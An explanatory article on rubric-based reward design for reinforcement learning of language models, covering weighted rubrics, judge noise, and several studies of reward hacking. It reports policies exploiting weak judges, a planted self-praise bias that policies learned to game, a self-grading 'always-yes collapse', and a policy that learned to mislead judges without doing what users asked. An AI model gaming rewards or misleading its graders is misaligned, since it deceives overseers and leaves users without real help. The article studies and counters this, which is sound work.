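The first step is to write criteria for the prompt and give each one a weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use four categories, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. With these weights, a rubric for the letter of advice might look like this:

| Criterion | Category | Weight | Letter A | Letter B |
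|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers both the parent's needs and the reader's | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Covers what the reader would lose by resigning, including the pension | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Includes an option between staying and moving, such as unpaid leave | Important | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows sympathy for how hard the decision is | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Includes a first step the reader could take | Optional | 0.3 | No | Yes |
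| Avoids using guilt to persuade the reader | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes | No |

The judge gives each criterion a mark of 1 if the letter meets it and 0 if it does not. The reward is then

reward = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

The weights add up to 4.6. Letter A scores 3.6 points, for a reward of 0.78, and letter B scores 2.0, for a reward of 0.43. If the other two letters in the group get rewards of 0.65 and 0.50, the average is 0.59, so GRPO makes the letters with rewards of 0.78 and 0.65 more likely and the other two less likely.

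The rubric score doesn't depend on whether the letter recommends moving, so two letters with opposite recommendations can both earn full marks. Grading against a single reference letter would not allow this. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is a special case of this formula with only one criterion.

### Training on rubrics in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. Language models wrote a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric. One question asked how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. Its essential criteria were applying the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours. GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

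The team compared the weighted sum above with a second way of turning a rubric into a reward, in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked better overall and didn't require anyone to choose weights by hand.

The main comparison was with a judge that gave the same kind of rating without a rubric. Rubrics improved on it by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, so 31% would raise a score of 20 to about 26. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more independent evidence, because that test has an answer key, while HealthBench uses rubrics and so resembles the training reward.

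Rubrics also did slightly better than a judge that rated responses by comparing them with the reference answer. A smaller experiment helps separate the effects of the rubric and the reference. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the reward was based on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A rating with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
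| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone added about 8 points, as did a rubric alone, and the two together added 12. The letter of advice has no reference answer, so the 32.0% result is the closest guide to how much a model-written rubric could help.

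The choice of criteria mattered more than their exact weights. Training with a separate rubric for each prompt worked better than training with one generic list for all of them. In another test, removing the category labels from the rubrics raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

### Why narrow questions are easier to judge

*Soft-SVeRL* measures how much a judge benefits from marking criteria separately. It used instructions whose constraints a program could check, so the researchers knew the right verdicts. When GPT-OSS-120B judged whole responses, it accepted 55% of the correct ones and rejected 71% of the wrong ones. When it judged one constraint at a time, it correctly identified 86% of the constraints that were met and 71% of those that were not. Youden's index, which measures how informative a noisy verdict is, rose from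 0.26 to 0.57.

Averaging several verdicts also reduces noise. If the judge's errors on K yes-or-no criteria are independent, they add a variance of at most 1/(4K) to the reward, so the standard deviation is at most 0.5 for a single verdict and at most about 0.2 for the average of six. Averaging helps less when errors tend to occur together.

The drawback is that incomplete responses get partial credit. Under the worked rubric, a letter that leaves out the pension but meets every other criterion still scores 0.78. This may be reasonable for a letter, but it is a problem when a response must meet every requirement to be useful.

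The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these instructions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists, GPT-OSS-120B judged the responses, and the reward was the share of items met. The score on IFEval, a test of such instructions, rose from 73.9% to 85.0%. Training with a rule-based verifier instead raised it to 88.9%, so the checklists and judge produced most of the verifier's gain.

Most of the remaining gap came from the checklists. After 200 steps, the score was 84.0% with DeepSeek-R1's checklists, 86.6% when the same judge used the dataset's actual constraints, and 87.2% with the rule-based verifier. Writing a complete checklist would be harder for a letter of advice, because the request does not state what a good letter needs.

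### Does the judge become less accurate during training?

A judge is a learned model, so a policy can learn to produce responses that the judge overrates. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Gunjal and colleagues had also used GPT-4o-mini. A panel of three stronger models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, checked the judges' scores but was not used in training.

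Every 25 steps, the team measured the share of criteria with newly earned credit that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

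The errors also affected results on HealthBench, an outside test. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the reward kept rising. With the strong judge, the score was still improving when training ended.

The judges made three kinds of mistake in roughly equal numbers. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied the required point without stating it, or covered a related topic instead. For example, a judge might decide that a letter covers the pension because it mentions "financial implications." The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

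Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training without using an outside panel. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in the prompt, then measure how much less probable those same responses are under the policy when the rubric is removed. A smaller difference means that the policy's ordinary responses have become more like its rubric-guided ones. This measure correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). With the weak judge, the measure and the panel's score both stopped improving midway through training, but the training reward did not indicate that it was time to stop. The team ran each setting only once, so the measure needs more testing.

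### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, a judge has many biases and nobody knows when the policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted a known bias. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and two judges. One judge gave an ordinary rubric score, and the other looked for a particular feature, which earned a bonus:

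reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the response has the feature, otherwise 0)

The features were certain words, good wishes, self-praise and a particular format. The team tested each on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, and on HealthBench. They recorded the rubric score separately from the reward, so they could see when the two diverged. They defined the start of hacking as the step by which this gap and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had both passed set thresholds.

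Hacking occurred in six of the eight settings:

| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio before hacking | Hacking began at step | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
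| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature is in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature is more common in poor responses. Self-praise was more common in poor responses, so training for quality discouraged it at first and the policy took longer to exploit it. The two settings without hacking were good wishes on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. The team suspects these features were too rare for the policy to discover in time. Egashira and colleagues saw a similar pattern with rare trigger phrases in verifiers.

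The damage was sometimes severe. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

The detector in the last column is a language-model agent that reads the prompts, responses, rubrics and total rewards in the training logs, but not the separate rubric scores. It found all six hacks by comparing early and late responses, and dated them to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which looked at one step at a time, each missed three hacks. All six runs contained a hack, so this test does not show how often the detector would raise a false alarm. A real judge also has several biases at once, which would make each one harder to recognise.

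### A judge that stayed accurate

The 26-billion-parameter judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, which estimates the probability that a final answer is correct, held up better. The researchers averaged its estimates over both orders of the options and adjusted them using 1,024 labelled answers from other models. They then kept the judge fixed while GRPO trained the policy on mathematics problems.

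With rewards from the judge, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% with rewards from an answer key and 72.8% with random rewards. The judge was slightly too strict for all 100 steps. Its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so the policy did not learn to exploit the judge.

**The researchers could measure this gap only because they had an answer key.** Without one, a rising average reward could mean either better answers or more undeserved credit, and developers have no answer key for the tasks where they most need a judge. A longer run might also have ended differently. Four of the six hacks that Wang and colleagues produced began after step 100, although their policy, tasks and rewards were different.

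A judge that is accurate on one set of problems may not be accurate on another. When the team trained only on problems that the policy usually failed, the average reward was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The judge was overconfident because it had been adjusted for a much smaller share of wrong answers. The policy still improved, and the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted did not grow during training. The team suggests correcting the estimates with about 100 labelled answers to hard problems, which again requires knowing the right answers.

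### Judges that reason before they score

A judge can also write out its reasoning before it gives a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges with and without this step. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge, both to label the training data for smaller judges and to evaluate the policies trained with those judges.

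Every judge without reasoning led to severe reward hacking, in which the reward reached its maximum while the gold judge's score fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each prompt raised its agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the policies still learned to exploit the 14-billion-parameter judge.

Policies trained with reasoning judges kept improving according to the gold judge. One based on Llama 3.1 8B also scored 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, close to OpenAI's o3. But this policy had learned to mislead the judges about the quality of its responses without doing what users asked. The researchers read about 100 of its responses, and all of them did this. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against this strategy did not help.

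These results make a high gold score hard to interpret. Raychev and colleagues had found that judges without reasoning usually trained better story writers, while Liu and colleagues found the opposite. But in both studies, the gold model gave high scores to policies whose faults were obvious when people examined the responses.

Reasoning also takes a lot of compute. The judges' agreement with the gold judge rose from 79.9 to 89.3 as their average reasoning length increased from 43 to 982 tokens. Because the judge has to reason about every response, Liu and colleagues used as many GPUs to run it as to train the policy. Having the judge compare responses in pairs made training take about six times as long.

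### When the policy grades itself

A developer can avoid running a second model by letting the policy grade its own responses, as DeepSeek does for V4. The risk is that training changes the judge along with the policy, so a higher reward alone doesn't show whether the responses have improved or the grading has become more lenient.

In *Soft-SVeRL*, a policy that graded itself without safeguards fell from 73.9% to 55.1% on IFEval over 400 steps, while its reward increased. The policy learned to mark almost every criterion as met, which the paper calls "always-yes collapse".

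They reduced the problem by also training the policy to grade correctly. For this, it was trained on examples with known labels and on those of its own recent responses for which repeated verdicts largely agreed. A penalty discouraged it from marking criteria as met in responses that had failed overall. With these safeguards and eight verdicts per criterion, the IFEval score reached 77.0% after 100 steps. The gain was much smaller than with the separate judge, although that run lasted 500 steps. The method still needs some labels from outside the policy to anchor its grading.

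### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a judge that marks every criterion correctly can reward poor responses if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel of three models to compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a 7-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

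A likely reason is that about 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for including something, while only about 9% depended on whether the content was true or avoided something undesirable. The policy learned to write longer responses with more claims, including more false ones. The worked rubric has the same flaw. Five of its six criteria are for including something, and a rambling letter that invents a pension rule could score 1.

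The problem is a wrong target rather than distribution shift, so keeping the judge accurate would not fix it. It also raises a question about the gains on HealthBench, where about three-quarters of the weight also rewards including content.

One remedy is to add criteria for what to avoid, called pitfalls, but it is hard to predict everything that could go wrong. Gunjal and colleagues got the same score, 37.2%, whether or not their model-written rubrics included pitfalls. They suggest that choosing useful ones may require human expertise. Mahmoud and colleagues propose testing more targeted pitfalls but have not done so.

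Developers can also give the judge less to decide. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends checking criteria with programs wherever possible, showing the judge only the information it needs, and keeping the scores for different criteria distinct when combining them. A program could enforce a word limit on the letter, which would prevent some of the padding. Rubrics can supplement verifiers too. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes mathematics rubrics that penalise unsound steps that a check of the final answer would miss.

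### Rubrics and preference-trained reward models

A preference pair records which response someone chose but not why. A reward model trained on many such pairs can learn qualities that people recognise but struggle to describe, such as the right tone for a letter to a worried reader. It can also learn people's preference for longer letters without anyone noticing. A rubric makes the reasons explicit and can set different requirements for each prompt, but it misses any quality its author didn't think to include.

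A reward model learns from annotators' comparisons of responses, whereas a rubric score depends on who wrote the criteria and how the judge interprets them. A language model often both writes and applies the criteria, so a rubric that looks objective may reflect only that model's standard for a good response.

Rubrics can also be based on human preferences. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues gave a language model a preferred and a rejected response and asked it to write criteria that explained the difference. They kept a rubric only if it led the model to choose the preferred response. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained on these rubrics averaged 70.1 on a set of reward-model tests, against 61.7 for the best existing judge of similar size. Some of this lead may come from a different starting model. The method makes preferences easier to inspect, but it preserves annotators' biases.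 If they preferred flattery, a criterion rewarding flattery would pass the filter.

Updating a reward model requires collecting new comparisons of the policy's current responses and training on them. A developer can change a rubric by editing a sentence, or replace the judge with a stronger one, without collecting any comparisons. But a training set needs many rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues' medical set contains about 155,000 criteria, so correcting a common flaw means having a model rewrite them or paying experts to do it. Scoring with a judge also takes more compute, because a judge may write hundreds of tokens per score, while a conventional reward model produces a number in one pass.

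A rubric is easy to edit, but an edit helps only after someone has found the problem. A fixed rubric covers the mistakes its author expected, and the policy may start making others during training. So developers still need to read current responses, even if they no longer need people to compare them in pairs.
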